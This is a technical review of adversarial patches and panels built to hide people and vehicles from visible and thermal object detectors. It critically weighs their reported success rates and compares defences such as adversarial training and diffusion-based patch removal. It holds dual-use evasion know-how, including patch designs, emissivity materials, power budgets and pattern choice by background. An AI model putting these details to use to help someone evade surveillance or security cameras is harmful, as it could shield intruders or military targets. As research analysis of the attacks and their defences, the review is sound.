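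*Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (Hu and Shi, 2023), from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in Chengdu, describes an attack on vehicle detectors that uses a cold pack behind a printed poster. The cold passes through thin paper, whereas the same paper over metal would hide the metal's emissivity. The particle swarm search first finds an outline that fools the thermal detector, then fills it with coloured squares that fool the visible one.

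The two-stage patch fooled both detectors in 98.17 per cent of LLVIP images after an average of 43 queries, compared with 89.73 per cent for Beihang's unified patch. Both methods generated a new pattern for each image. With a single colour instead of coloured squares, the two-stage patch reached 90.00 per cent, so the second stage added about 8 percentage points.

In the physical trial, cameras filmed a vehicle from five directions within 30 degrees of the front. The thermal detector missed it every time. The visible detector missed it in 50 per cent of the images from one side and 81.8 per cent from the other, so the patch fooled both cameras in at most half of the images from its worst angle. The trial was probably small, since nine images out of eleven would give 81.8 per cent. It had no control and did not use a drone.

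### Colours that warm in the sun

CDUPatch, by Long and colleagues, is designed to fool visible and thermal cameras with only a printed pattern. Colours warm differently in sunlight, so a printed board on a car roof also produces a thermal pattern. Long, Jiang and Yao work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, the armed forces' research academy, and Ma works at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution.

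The researchers photographed boards covered with colour gradients using both cameras. They then trained a small network, which they call an adapter, to predict the thermal grey of a point from its three colour values. It minimises the average squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the colour at point $i$, $f(x_i)$ the predicted grey and $y_i$ the grey that the thermal camera recorded. Because the computer can trace a change in the thermal detector's score back through the adapter to the print, it can adjust each colour for both detectors at once. The method averages over many vehicles and produces one patch for all of them, unlike the Beihang and two-stage searches.

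The adapter treats each point separately, so it ignores heat spreading from dark areas to the light ones beside them. It also ties each colour to one shade of grey, so the designer can't choose the visible and thermal patterns independently, as Tsinghua's clothing partly allows. The bigger problem is that the simulation gave night images a thermal pattern that only sunshine could have produced. This affects the night images in DroneVehicle and 24 of the 26 scenes in LLVIP, a dataset on which CDUPatch scored 63.0 to 73.2 per cent.

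### The digital results on DroneVehicle

The next table gives the ASR in digital tests on DroneVehicle. It includes the patch that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed in 2019 for ordinary cameras, and MEC-Patch, from August 2026.

| Patch | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 11.2% | 8.8% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Two-stage patch (2023) | 31.6% | 28.2% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
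| Thys and co-authors' patch (2019) | 33.3% | 29.5% | 21.8% | 26.6% |
| Beihang's unified patch (2023) | 46.9% | 41.6% | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| CDUPatch (2025) | 70.4% | 66.7% | 57.5% | 63.2% |
| MEC-Patch (2026) | 72.5% | 77.7% | 81.7% | 64.1% |

The gap of about 55 to 59 points between CDUPatch and random patches shows that the optimisation works in simulation. The two-stage patch fell from 98.17 per cent to about a quarter, but the original figure was the share of fresh searches that succeeded, while Long and colleagues wanted a single patch that works on many vehicles. Their test also reversed the order of the two older designs, putting Beihang's patch ahead. The academy's researchers had no obvious motive to make the two-stage patch look weak, since Yao and Jiang are co-authors of its later journal version.

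These rates average the visible and thermal results, so they do not measure how often a vehicle escapes both cameras. On MSDrone, which the group recorded with its own drones, CDUPatch scored 71.5 per cent against YOLOv5, exactly the average of its 69.2 per cent for the visible detector and 73.8 for the thermal one. The YOLOv8 result is also the average of its two rates. By the limits given earlier, the patch fooled both YOLOv5 detectors together in 43.0 to 69.2 per cent of cases. Averaging also explains how a patch for ordinary cameras can outscore the two-stage patch, since a pattern that fooled every visible detector and no thermal one would score 50 per cent.

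CDUPatch had an attack success rate (ASR) of 45.2 to 57.4 per cent against detectors it was not optimised for. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced its ASR against YOLOv5 only from 75.6 to 64.0 per cent, so it does more than push detection scores just below the threshold.

### CDUPatch in front of a drone

The physical tests used a printed board on a car roof and commercial drones carrying both visible and thermal cameras. The example images show detectors missing the car from various sides, against several backgrounds and at distances of 10 to 80 metres. The group reports that three versions of the patch each stayed effective out to 90 or 100 metres and from every direction around the car, provided the camera was within about 50 or 60 degrees of the favourable angle.

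The paper doesn't state what success rate counts as "effective", how many cars or flights the ranges come from, or how the detectors performed on the same cars without a patch on the same flights. The ranges are much longer than in any clothing trial, which is plausible for a large pattern on a flat roof, but they aren't measured success rates.

One experiment does give numbers and a control, boards in a single colour. These hid vehicles from the thermal detector in 4.6 to 10.9 per cent of cases and from the visible-light detector in 2.9 to 5.5 per cent, compared with 75.6 and 71.5 per cent for CDUPatch. The paper presents this as a real-world test, but both CDUPatch figures also appear among the digital results for YOLOv5 on MSDrone, so it is unclear whether they came from film of a real board.

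### Materials chosen for their emissivity

*MEC-Patch* comes from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, the thermal-camera company Raytron and City University of Hong Kong. None of the three belongs to the armed forces. The pattern doesn't depend on sunshine because it is built from materials with different emissivities. Materials of the same colour can have very different emissivities, so the designer can choose the visible and thermal patterns more freely than with a printed pattern.

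Choosing from a list of materials has no gradient to optimise, so the team used a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates good candidates. It scores each candidate on attack success, colour match with the background and area covered, and keeps those that no other candidate beats on all three. After each round, the program gives more weight to scenes in which the detector still finds vehicles confidently. This reweighting raised the final ASR by about 15 points compared with equal weights.

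MEC-Patch's lead over CDUPatch in the table is less certain than it looks. The MEC-Patch team evidently copied the figures for the random patch and three earlier designs from Long and colleagues, since they match to the last digit. *MEC-Patch* also counts a vehicle as hidden if the detector finds it but assigns the wrong category, while Long and colleagues measure the drop in detections. In a separate simulation with snow, desert and city streets at night, MEC-Patch's ASR was 53.5 to 59.0 per cent, compared with 15.2 to 21.4 for Beihang's patch and at most 1.4 for random ones.

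All these results are digital, because the team made no patch and filmed no vehicle. The simulation also leaves out the reflected sky, which matters on a roof seen from a drone. For two materials with emissivities of 0.9 and 0.2 on a roof at 15 °C, emission alone gives a difference in radiation of about 274 watts per square metre in any weather. With reflection included, the difference is about 156 under a clear sky that is effectively at −40 °C, and about 18 under low cloud at 10 °C, where the pattern almost disappears.

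### When the two images don't line up

Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, object that all these patterns leave the target in the same place in the visible and thermal images. Their method, CamoShift, camouflages a patch as rust or dried mud and predicts its thermal appearance with an adapter, much as CDUPatch does. It then shifts the target's thermal image away from its visible image by at most 12 pixels for small objects and 48 for the largest. A fused detector then combines the vehicle in one image with background from the other.

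The authors work at Beijing University of Technology, Peking University, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an institute of CASIC, a state-owned defence contractor that makes missiles but is not part of the armed forces.

No patch can move a car's heat sideways, so the program cuts the vehicle out of the stored thermal image, fills the hole and pastes the vehicle back in elsewhere. The team justifies the shift as a model of cameras whose exposure times or frame rates differ while the target moves. CamoShift's success depends partly on a sensor fault that the attacker doesn't control. A 12-pixel error is realistic, though. If a thermal camera records its image a tenth of a second after the colour camera, a car at 50 km/h has moved 1.4 metres, which is 14 pixels when each pixel covers 10 centimetres of road. An operator can test for this weakness without a patch by filming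 moving vehicles and checking how often the fused detector misses cars that the separate detectors find.

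## Patches whose thermal pattern can be changed

Most of the patterns described so far are fixed once the material is cut, but the conditions around them change. Sometimes the contrast within the pattern fades, as with aerogel clothing in hot air or metal film on a car that has cooled to the temperature of its surroundings. At other times the pattern stays sharp but the background changes, and a detector that missed a person in front of a wall may find the same person in front of trees. Military camouflage has a similar problem. According to the review *Recent Advances in Graphene Adaptive Thermal Camouflage Devices* (2024), a coating of fixed emissivity hides a target only while the background temperature stays constant.

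Two Chinese groups have built panels whose thermal pattern can be changed electrically. In *AdvDisplay* (AAAI 2025), Li, Wan and colleagues at Xidian University in Xi'an control the temperature of each element. In *AdvDyn*, Chen and colleagues control each element's emissivity. Both panels need a power supply, although the field has otherwise moved from powered heat sources towards passive materials, as *Thermal Topology Collapse* describes. Neither study shows that changing the pattern works better than the best fixed pattern under the same conditions.

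### Setting the temperature of each element

A thermoelectric cooler is a small plate containing two kinds of semiconductor. An electric current through it moves heat from one face to the other, cooling the first and warming the second. Reversing the current swaps the cool and warm faces. The Xidian board is an array of these plates, each of which can be set to any temperature between 20 and 50 °C. The warming and cooling pastes in *HOTCOLD Block* provide only one warm and one cool shade, which fade as the pastes run out.

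A sensor measures each element's temperature, and a controller adjusts the current by a rule that is standard in industry:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the controller's output, $e$ is the gap between the desired and measured temperatures, and the constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ weight the three terms. The first term responds to the present gap, the second to a gap that persists, and the third to how fast the gap is closing, which helps prevent overshooting.

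To search for a pattern on a computer, the team first had to know which grey each temperature produces. It took 1,000 thermal images while warming an element from 20 to 50 °C and fitted a curve to them. The search then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + \lambda_1\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(T_{i,j}-T_{i+1,j})^2+(T_{i,j}-T_{i,j+1})^2} + \lambda_2\sum_{i,j}|T_{i,j}-T_{\text{air}}|$$

where $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the detector's average objectness score for the people in the images, $T_{i,j}$ is the temperature of the element in row $i$ and column $j$, and $T_{\text{air}}$ is the air temperature. The middle term discourages large differences between neighbours, because heat leaking between them would blur the pattern. The last term saves electricity by keeping elements close to the air temperature. The black-box search draws candidate patterns from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best, and shifts and stretches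 the distribution towards them for the next round.

Adding the two extra terms reduced the board's power from 253.8 to 196.2 watts, but it also lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in simulation from 59.6 to 48.2 per cent. At the lower power, a 100 watt-hour battery, about the size of a large laptop's, would last half an hour. All of the electricity also becomes heat, roughly twice as much as a resting person gives off, and this heat is released near the person holding the board.

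### The Xidian board's controls

The digital test used YOLOv5 and images of people whom the detector had found with high confidence, so average precision (AP) started at 100 per cent.

| Pattern | AP under attack |
|---|---|
| *AdvDisplay*, optimised | 41.2% |
| *HOTCOLD Block* | 53.7% |
| Tsinghua's 2022 clothing pattern | 64.1% |
| Tsinghua's bulbs | 84.4% |
| *AdvDisplay*, random temperatures | 87.2% |

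Li and colleagues write that the board reduces AP "by" 41.2 per cent, but their figures show that AP fell to 41.2 per cent, which is a larger drop. They don't state whether the patterns they compared it with covered the same area of the body.

In ASR, the optimised pattern's lead over the random one was smaller, at 48.2 against 29.6 per cent, and the random figure looks unreliable. Random temperatures reached 11.7 per cent on a board with fewer elements and 13.7 per cent on a larger board with more. There is no obvious physical reason for a board of intermediate size to do twice as well as either. More likely, each figure comes from one or a few random arrangements, and some work much better than others. This adds to the doubt about Tsinghua's 2026 trial, which apparently used a single random coat.

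In the physical trial, a volunteer held the board 2 metres from a low-resolution thermal camera, and the detector missed the volunteer in 96.1 per cent of cases, twice the digital rate. The rate fell to about 42 per cent at 5 metres and was 12.1 points lower outdoors than indoors. It stayed high when the volunteer turned by up to 30 degrees. The only control was a second volunteer with empty hands, whom the detector found. The team did not film a switched-off board or a plain one of the same size, although Tsinghua's blank cardboard panel had lowered AP by about 15 per cent in 2021. The paper does not state the number of images.

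The trial did not test the board's main advantage either. Li and colleagues report no experiment in which the board changed its pattern to suit a different background or air temperature. They point out that they can replace a failed pattern without building a new board, which saves time in the laboratory but doesn't show that switching patterns helps in use.

### Changing emissivity instead

*AdvDyn* comes mainly from the National University of Defense Technology, a military university that also funded the work. Two of its authors are from the physics school of Xiangtan University, a civilian institution. The defence university's materials laboratory had worked on changeable thermal camouflage for years, including in *Manipulating metals for adaptive thermal camouflage* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

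*Electrode Engineering for High‐Durability Variable‐Emissivity Devices Based on Reversible Copper Electrodeposition* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the laboratory, describes one such device. A voltage deposits a thin layer of copper inside a sealed device. Copper has a low emissivity, so a surface warmer than its surroundings then looks cooler. Reversing the voltage dissolves the copper. Six of the study's authors also worked on *AdvDyn*, but the *AdvDyn* paper does not confirm that its panel uses the same device.

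A change in emissivity leaves the surface temperature almost unchanged. To a good approximation, the difference in apparent temperature between the two states is

$$\Delta T_{\text{app}} \approx \Delta\varepsilon\,(T - T_{\text{sur}})$$

where $\Delta\varepsilon$ is the change in emissivity, $T$ the surface temperature and $T_{\text{sur}}$ the temperature of the surroundings that the surface reflects. Chen and colleagues report an emissivity change of 0.32 and an apparent difference of 2 to 3 °C. By this formula, their panel was about 6 to 9 degrees warmer than its surroundings. If it had been only 2 degrees warmer, the difference would have been about 0.6 °C, and the pattern would almost have vanished. A panel that changes its emissivity can therefore switch patterns but can't restore the contrast that a fixed metal film loses in the same conditions.

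Hou, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thermoelectric device for active thermal concealment, deception and messaging* that thermoelectric elements can create thermal contrast at any air temperature. They built a flexible panel at Wuhan University that cooled to about 19 °C below the surrounding air and warmed to about 85 °C above it. They tested whether an object behind the panel disappeared from a thermal image or appeared as a different shape, but did not run a neural-network detector.

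The Wuhan panel had difficulty staying cold because the heat it removed from the front collected at the back. Without metal heat sinks, it kept its surface 4.5 degrees below the starting temperature for only 4 or 5 seconds. Heat sinks extended this to 23 seconds but nearly tripled the panel's weight and made it inflexible. Li and colleagues do not report how long the Xidian board held its pattern.

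### Power, weight, speed and visibility

| Device | What changes | Power | Weight | Time to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdvDisplay* board | Temperature | 196.2 W | Not reported | Not reported |
| Wuhan panel | Temperature | 1.1 to 6.4 W | 93 g with heat sinks | 2.7 s to cool, 2.0 s to recover |
| *AdvDyn* panel | Emissivity | Not in the main paper | Not in the main paper | Not in the main paper |
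| He and colleagues' large rigid device | Emissivity | Not reported | Not reported | 8 s to low emissivity, 4 s back |
| Heated T-shirt | Temperature and visible colour | Total not reported | Not reported | 50 s |

The Wuhan panel is about the size of a playing card. Scaled up to the area of the Xidian board, it would need about 30 to 170 watts and weigh about 2.5 kilograms without a battery, which is the best available hint of what the Xidian board might weigh. The 2.03-second response that Hou and colleagues advertise is the panel's recovery time, and cooling takes 2.71 seconds. They also say emissivity devices take minutes to respond, but He and colleagues measured 8 seconds.

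Changing emissivity probably takes less electricity than running the Wuhan panel, which draws up to about 1,300 watts per square metre. From the current and voltage that He and colleagues report, their large rigid device would draw about 185 watts per square metre while the copper forms, after a brief initial surge. However, the copper slowly dissolves by itself, so more may have to be deposited regularly to keep the device reflective. The flexible versions that clothing would require changed emissivity less, by only 0.18 at 8 to 14 micrometres, and parts of the electrode had come loose after 1,000 cycles.

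None of the studies measured how easily a person would notice the device. The Xidian board is a hand-held panel that anyone can see. The T-shirt in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* comes closest to being inconspicuous, because it looks plain black until heaters make the dye transparent and reveal a coloured print. But the wearer can only turn its one pattern on or off. The dye also starts to clear at about 28 °C, so a hot day could reveal the print without the heaters.

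### What adapting to the scene means

The search in *AdvDyn* compares the detector's internal description of a person wearing the patch with its description of the background. It minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{N_b}\sum\log(1-D_b)\;-\;\frac{1}{N_t}\sum\log D_t$$

where $D_b$ compares parts of the patched person with parts of the background, $D_t$ compares the patched person with the same person without the patch, and $N_b$ and $N_t$ are the numbers of comparisons. Chen and colleagues call both quantities similarities. Read that way, the formula would make the person stand out from the background and still look like a person, the opposite of their aim. It makes sense if both are distances from 0 (identical) to 1 (very different). Lowering $D_b$ from 0.8 to 0.3 then reduces its contribution from 1.61 to 0.36, so the search moves the person's features towards those of the background.

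The calculation accounts for the scene through $D_b$, because a street full of straight edges and a field full of leaves activate different parts of the network. Chen and colleagues produced three patterns, one for general use, one for urban backgrounds and one for fields, but they describe only briefly how they derived the urban and field patterns. The panel does not sense its surroundings, so somebody has to choose between these precomputed patterns. They list automatic sensing as future work.

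In simulation, the general pattern had an ASR of 81.18 per cent against YOLOv5 on the FLIR street images, compared with 5.43 per cent for a random patch and 15.78 to 23.66 per cent for reproductions of the Tsinghua and Beihang patterns at the same area. It transferred well to RetinaNet, at 85.83 per cent, but reached only 23.95 per cent against YOLOv8, the newest detector tested. The abstract gives 95.59 per cent and a 60.51-point loss of AP in one sentence, but the first figure comes from the team's own images and the second from the FLIR images.

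### Switching against staying fixed

The physical trials used a detection threshold of 0.3, which makes attacks much harder than Tsinghua's 0.7 does. Without a patch, the detector found 98.7 per cent of people at 2 to 8 metres and up to 45 degrees to either side. The team first tested its three patterns as fixed patches made from passive materials, then showed the field and urban patterns on the switchable panel. The table gives the outdoor ASR.

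| Pattern | Fixed patch, field | Fixed patch, city | Panel, field | Panel, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 82.42% | 52.78% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Made for fields | 91.18% | 31.03% | 82.35% | 41.67% |
| Made for cities | 68.57% | 80.43% | 68.63% | 56.25% |

The abstract attributes a maximum of 91.55 per cent to switching, but this figure appears in neither set of results. The closest figure, 91.18 per cent, belongs to a fixed patch, and the panel's best result was 82.35 per cent. The abstract also compares its maximum with a 76.55 per cent average for fixed patches, which includes their weak result in the city.

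The fixed patches are fairly good evidence that the right pattern depends on the background. In the city, the urban pattern beat the general one by almost 28 percentage points. In the field, the matching pattern led by about 9 points, not the 28.4 per cent given in the text. The percentages are consistent with samples of only about 30 to 90 images each, so the 9-point lead could be due to chance, but the 28-point lead probably isn't.

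On the panel, the matching pattern outperformed the other by 13.7 percentage points in the field and 14.6 in the city. These percentages are consistent with 51 field images and 48 city images, so each lead would be seven images. Either lead could be due to chance, though both are in the expected direction.

Even if the leads are real, they overstate the benefit of switching, because a fixed pattern is unsuited to only one of the two places. For someone who spends equal time in both, the panel would average about 69 per cent with switching and 62 per cent if it always showed the urban pattern. The general pattern on a fixed patch averaged about 68 per cent without any electronics, so switching gained little more than the panel lost through its coarser pattern and probably weaker contrast. Swapping between two fixed patches would have averaged 86 per cent.

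A fair test would film the same person in the same places with the panel showing the general pattern, the matching pattern and a single uniform shade. Chen and colleagues did not show the general pattern on the panel, and they report no outdoor results for a uniform panel or ordinary clothes. They also tested one person at a time. In practice, the wearer would have to know what is behind them in the camera's view, and this may differ between two cameras on opposite sides of a street, with a building in one view and trees in the other.

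## Training and filtering detectors to resist thermal patches

Defenders can retrain the detector on disturbed images, or run a program that finds a patch and paints it out before detection. In published tests, retraining cut one pattern's success rate from 86 to 28 per cent, but another's only from 86 to 75 per cent. Painting out patches worked well in its designers' tests but poorly in another group's. Nearly all of these tests used stored images with simulated patterns, so they are weak evidence of how well the defences would work against a real coat in front of a real camera.

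### Adversarial training and its price

In ordinary training, the computer shows the network an image, compares its boxes with the hand-drawn ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Adversarial training first changes the image so that the error is as large as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\tilde{x}-x|\le\epsilon} L_{\text{det}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),y\big)\Big]$$

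Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the hand-drawn boxes, $\tilde{x}$ the changed image, $f_\theta$ the detector with weights $\theta$, and $L_{\text{det}}$ the detection error. The limit $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

Beihang University's tests limit image changes to 8 grey levels out of 255. Nobody could produce such small, precise changes with heat, so an attacker would have to alter the digital image after the camera records it. A thermal patch changes a limited area by far more than 8 levels.

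Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on undisturbed images. The Beihang tests measure accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), the AP at an IoU of 0.5 averaged over classes such as person and car. On the FLIR street images, YOLOv8 reached an mAP of 68.7 per cent after ordinary training and 45.1 per cent after adversarial training with Zhang and Wang's 2019 method.

### The order of the greys

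*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in May 2026, tries to reduce that loss by using the relative brightness of classes in thermal images. The grey values of cars and people differ between a clear day, cloud and dusk, but the order of the classes from dark to light often stays the same. For each training image, the Beihang team averages the grey values inside the boxes of each class and in the background, then ranks the averages. Ranking ignores the size of the differences, so it still works when a camera rescales its greys.

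Some pairs of classes keep their order more reliably than others. The team measures this for classes $a$ and $b$ by

$$\varphi_{ab} = \left|\frac{1}{N_{ab}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{ab}}\operatorname{sgn}\big(R_a^{(i)}-R_b^{(i)}\big)\right|$$

where $N_{ab}$ is the number of images that contain both classes, $R_a^{(i)}$ is the rank of class $a$ in image $i$, and sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. If people look lighter than trucks in 90 of 100 images, the result is 0.8. If they look lighter in 50, it is 0.

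A patch of moderate size rarely makes a person darker on average than the background. If the person's average grey is 150, the background's is 100 and the patch's is 40, a patch covering 15 per cent of the person's box lowers the box's average to 133.5, still above the background's. The patch would have to cover about 45 per cent of the box to reverse the order. Hot weather can reverse it without any patch, and the paper lists extreme air temperatures among the conditions in which the method may fail.

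### How the order enters the loss

During training, the program also ranks the greys inside the boxes that the detector itself predicts. If the detector labels a warm stretch of wall as a person, the average for "person" is wrong and the order may be wrong too. The program compares the two orders with the Spearman rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{k}(R_k-R'_k)^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes compared, $R_k$ the true rank of class $k$ and $R'_k$ its rank in the detector's boxes. The result is 1 if the orders agree and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

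Ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so the computer has no slope to follow and can't minimise the disagreement directly. The team uses $\rho$ to decide how much each image counts in training:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^{\rho}\,w_i^{S}\,L_{\text{det}}^{i},\qquad w^{\rho}=1-\ln(0.5\,\rho+1),\qquad w^{S}=(0.95+0.1\,S)^{1.1}$$

$N$ is the number of images in a training step, $L_{\text{det}}^{i}$ is the detection error on image $i$, and $S$ is the average of $\varphi$ over all the pairs of classes in the image. Suppose the classes in an image, from darkest to lightest, are background, motorcycle, person and car. If the detector's boxes give the right order, $w^{\rho}$ is 0.59. If they swap person and car, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the weight rises to 0.66. If they reverse the whole order, the weight is 1.69, so the image counts nearly three times as much as one with the right order.

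The detector therefore trains more on images where its boxes contradict the expected order, in which people look lighter than their surroundings, but it never learns this as an explicit rule. The method compares greys during training but not when the detector is in use, so it doesn't slow detection, and it lengthened training by only about 4 per cent.

### Clean, corrupted and attacked images

The table gives the mAP of YOLOv8 on the FLIR images. The attack changes every pixel slightly, and the other disturbances are blurring and two kinds of random noise. SALC is a 2024 method that combines adversarial training with changes to the network.

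| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Blur | Salt noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.7% | 7.9% | 46.6% | 49.9% | 45.6% |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 45.1% | 38.2% | 35.6% | 37.6% | 31.5% |
| The same with grey order | 59.1% | 49.2% | 41.5% | 51.5% | 47.2% |
| SALC | 59.2% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 50.8% | 45.8% |
| SALC with grey order | 63.6% | 52.9% | 44.4% | 54.2% | 51.2% |

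Adding the grey order improved every score. With Zhang and Wang's method, it recovered 14 of the 23.6 points lost on clean images and raised the mAP under attack by 11 points. But the abstract's claim of better clean accuracy holds mainly in comparison with other adversarially trained detectors. Of the six networks tested, only the older SSD did slightly better than its ordinarily trained version. In the table, the best retrained detector is 5.1 points worse than the ordinary one on clean images and 2.2 points worse on blurred ones.

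It is less clear that the physics produces the gain. Any scheme that gives more weight to difficult images might help, and the team didn't test one based on the detection error alone. The closest comparison, a method that weights classes, raised YOLOv8's average over clean and disturbed M3FD images from 53.9 to 57.4 per cent, while the grey order raised it to 63.8. The stability weight $w^{S}$ can change an image's importance by only about 6 per cent either way, yet adding it raised the mAP on clean M3FD images by 2.8 points. The tables give one result per setting, so part of that gain may be ordinary variation between training runs.

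The Beihang team argues that the method helps more when there are more classes to rank. With the transformer DINO and SALC, the average rose by nearly 8 points on M3FD, which has six classes, and by about 6 on KAIST, which has little besides pedestrians and background and so usually only one pair to rank. But it rose by only about 5 points on FLIR, which has more classes than either, so the number of classes is at most part of the explanation. Footage from a camera that watches a fence for people would resemble KAIST more than M3FD.

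### The same training against an insulating patch

The experiment with Beihang's own insulating patch from 2023 matters more to a guard. The team simulated the patch on stored FLIR images of people whom YOLOv8 had detected with high confidence. The patch hid 71.39 per cent of them from the detector trained with SALC and 65.63 per cent from the one that also used the grey order. AP under attack rose from 25.62 to 35.61 per cent.

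The patch still hid about two in three people. The search designs a new patch for each image and apparently ran against each retrained detector, which is a harder test than using patches made for an older network. The small gain is also unsurprising because the training images contained slight changes to every pixel but no patches. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* does not report filming a real patch.

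### Random patches and an extra class

*Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (Strack, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) introduced the earliest defence designed for thermal patches, which put patches into the training images. The team worked at the universities of Freiburg and Tokyo and Japan's National Institute of Informatics. One member had also worked on *HOTCOLD Block*, which was among the attacks they tested.

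One training method pastes a random number of squares into each training image, varying their size, angle and position. Each square is black, filled with random noise, or shows the image beneath it with its grey levels inverted. The network learns to detect both people and patches, and classification errors for people count nine times as much as those for patches. Training took no longer than usual because it needs no attack algorithm. A version that generated optimised patches took five times as long and performed about as well.

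The table gives the AP of YOLOv5 on thermal images, averaged over five runs.

| Test | Ordinary training | Random patches and extra class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| Patch of random noise | 64.4% | 80.8% |
| *HOTCOLD Block* | 36.2% | 76.4% |
| Beihang's insulating patch (other images) | 50.1% | 91.3% |

Once the network had trained on random squares, the optimised warm and cold blocks lowered AP by only about 4 points more than random noise did. Strack and colleagues conclude that thermal patches are less dangerous than earlier papers had suggested. They point out that *HOTCOLD Block* tested its attack on undefended detectors, and that Beihang tested its patch only against defences designed for small pixel changes.

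Their conclusion applies to patches that a real material could reproduce, but they tested only simulated attacks. They argue that digital tests are the worst case because real patches lose some of their effect. In several trials described earlier, however, the attack worked better in front of a camera than in simulation. The main test set was also small, with 84 images containing 154 people. The *HOTCOLD Block* result for the ordinary detector varied by about 14 points between runs, though the 40-point gain is much larger.

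### Finding the patch and painting it out

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, leave the detector unchanged and repair the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Their program, DIFFender, comes from Beihang and Tsinghua and works on both colour and thermal images.

Adding noise to the whole image and removing it again doesn't solve the problem. A little noise leaves the patch intact, while enough noise to destroy the patch also damages the rest of the picture. The team noticed that with a medium amount of noise, the model restores the scene in much the same way each time but restores the patch differently. It uses this difference to locate the patch:

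$$\hat{M} = \text{Binarize}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(x_a^{i}-x_b^{i}\big)\right)$$

Here $x_a^{i}$ is the image restored with a text prompt such as "adversarial", $x_b^{i}$ is the image restored with an empty prompt, and $m = 3$ is the number of repetitions. The program marks every pixel where the average difference exceeds a threshold, then smooths and widens the marked area. In the last stage, the diffusion model fills this area with content that fits the surroundings. Filling takes many steps, compared with one for finding the patch, so the team suggests filling only when the program has found a patch.

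The model had been trained almost entirely on colour pictures, so the team first adapted it to thermal images by adding an extra "word" learned from ten of them. They then adjusted its prompts on eight attacked images from a single type of attack, rewarding restored images with even temperatures and sharp edges. The table gives the results for YOLOv3 on 128 stored night-time images from LLVIP, each showing a person the detector had found with high confidence.

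| Defence | Missed on clean images | ASR, insulating patch | ASR, unified patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| JPEG compression | 1.6% | 83.6% | 62.5% |
| Total variation minimisation (smoothing) | 10.2% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| DIFFender without thermal adaptation | 42.2% | 47.7% | 24.2% |
| DIFFender | 7.0% | 14.8% | 10.2% |

DIFFender cut the attack success rate (ASR) by about 70 to 79 percentage points. At least some of the remaining ASR may come from the repair itself, which made the detector miss 7.0 per cent of people who wore no patch. These misses would matter more on a real site than the table suggests, because almost nobody who walks past the camera wears a patch. The team also counted only missed people. When the program fills in the missing part of a picture, it could add a warm shape that looks like a person, and the ASR would not include that false alarm.

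### The one test with a real patch

Wei and colleagues also filmed people wearing the unified patch that the Beihang group had designed for colour and thermal cameras, and ran the footage through DIFFender. The attack success rate fell from 76.6 to 19.5 per cent when the wearer faced the camera, and from 53.9 to 28.9 per cent when the wearer turned by 30 degrees. The defence therefore helped least at the angle where the attack was already weakest. The paper's ten percentages are all consistent with 128 frames per test. The paper gives no rate for repaired footage of people without a patch.

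Both attacks in these experiments place an evenly dark shape on the body, and both came from the same Beihang group as the defence. The wearer used a patch made for the unprotected detector. The team tested attacks designed with knowledge of DIFFender on colour photographs. One of them reduced the accuracy of an undefended image classifier to zero, but with DIFFender the classifier still reached 88.3 per cent. The team reports no test of such attacks on thermal images.

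### Defence tests inside the attack papers

Teams that design attacks sometimes test defences against them, and usually report that the defences help little. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, the 2022 Tsinghua paper, the best defence reportedly raised the AP of YOLOv3 under simulated attack only from 12.3 to 36.8 per cent. In the group's 2026 study of clothing designed on a 3D model, Zhu and colleagues tested nine defences, again in simulation. Adversarial training, the most effective, lowered the ASR against YOLOv9 by 11.28 points, from 86.38 to 75.10 per cent. Adding random dark patches to the training images, similar to the Japanese idea, lowered it by 9.18 points.

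Three programs that look for patches and remove them did no better. DIFFender lowered the ASR by 10.27 points, PAD by 9.58 and SAC by 8.67. The Tsinghua team used the published code and does not say whether it adapted DIFFender to thermal images. Adaptation matters, as the table above shows, but even the unadapted version cut the ASR of Beihang's insulating patch by nearly 37 points. The clothing is probably harder to repair because its many small dark squares cover the body from all sides, so a program that painted over all of them would have to reconstruct most of the person's image.

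Simple filters lowered the ASR by 3.85 to 7.31 points. One reduces 256 grey levels to 64, which removes differences of a few levels but leaves a black square on a grey coat almost unchanged.

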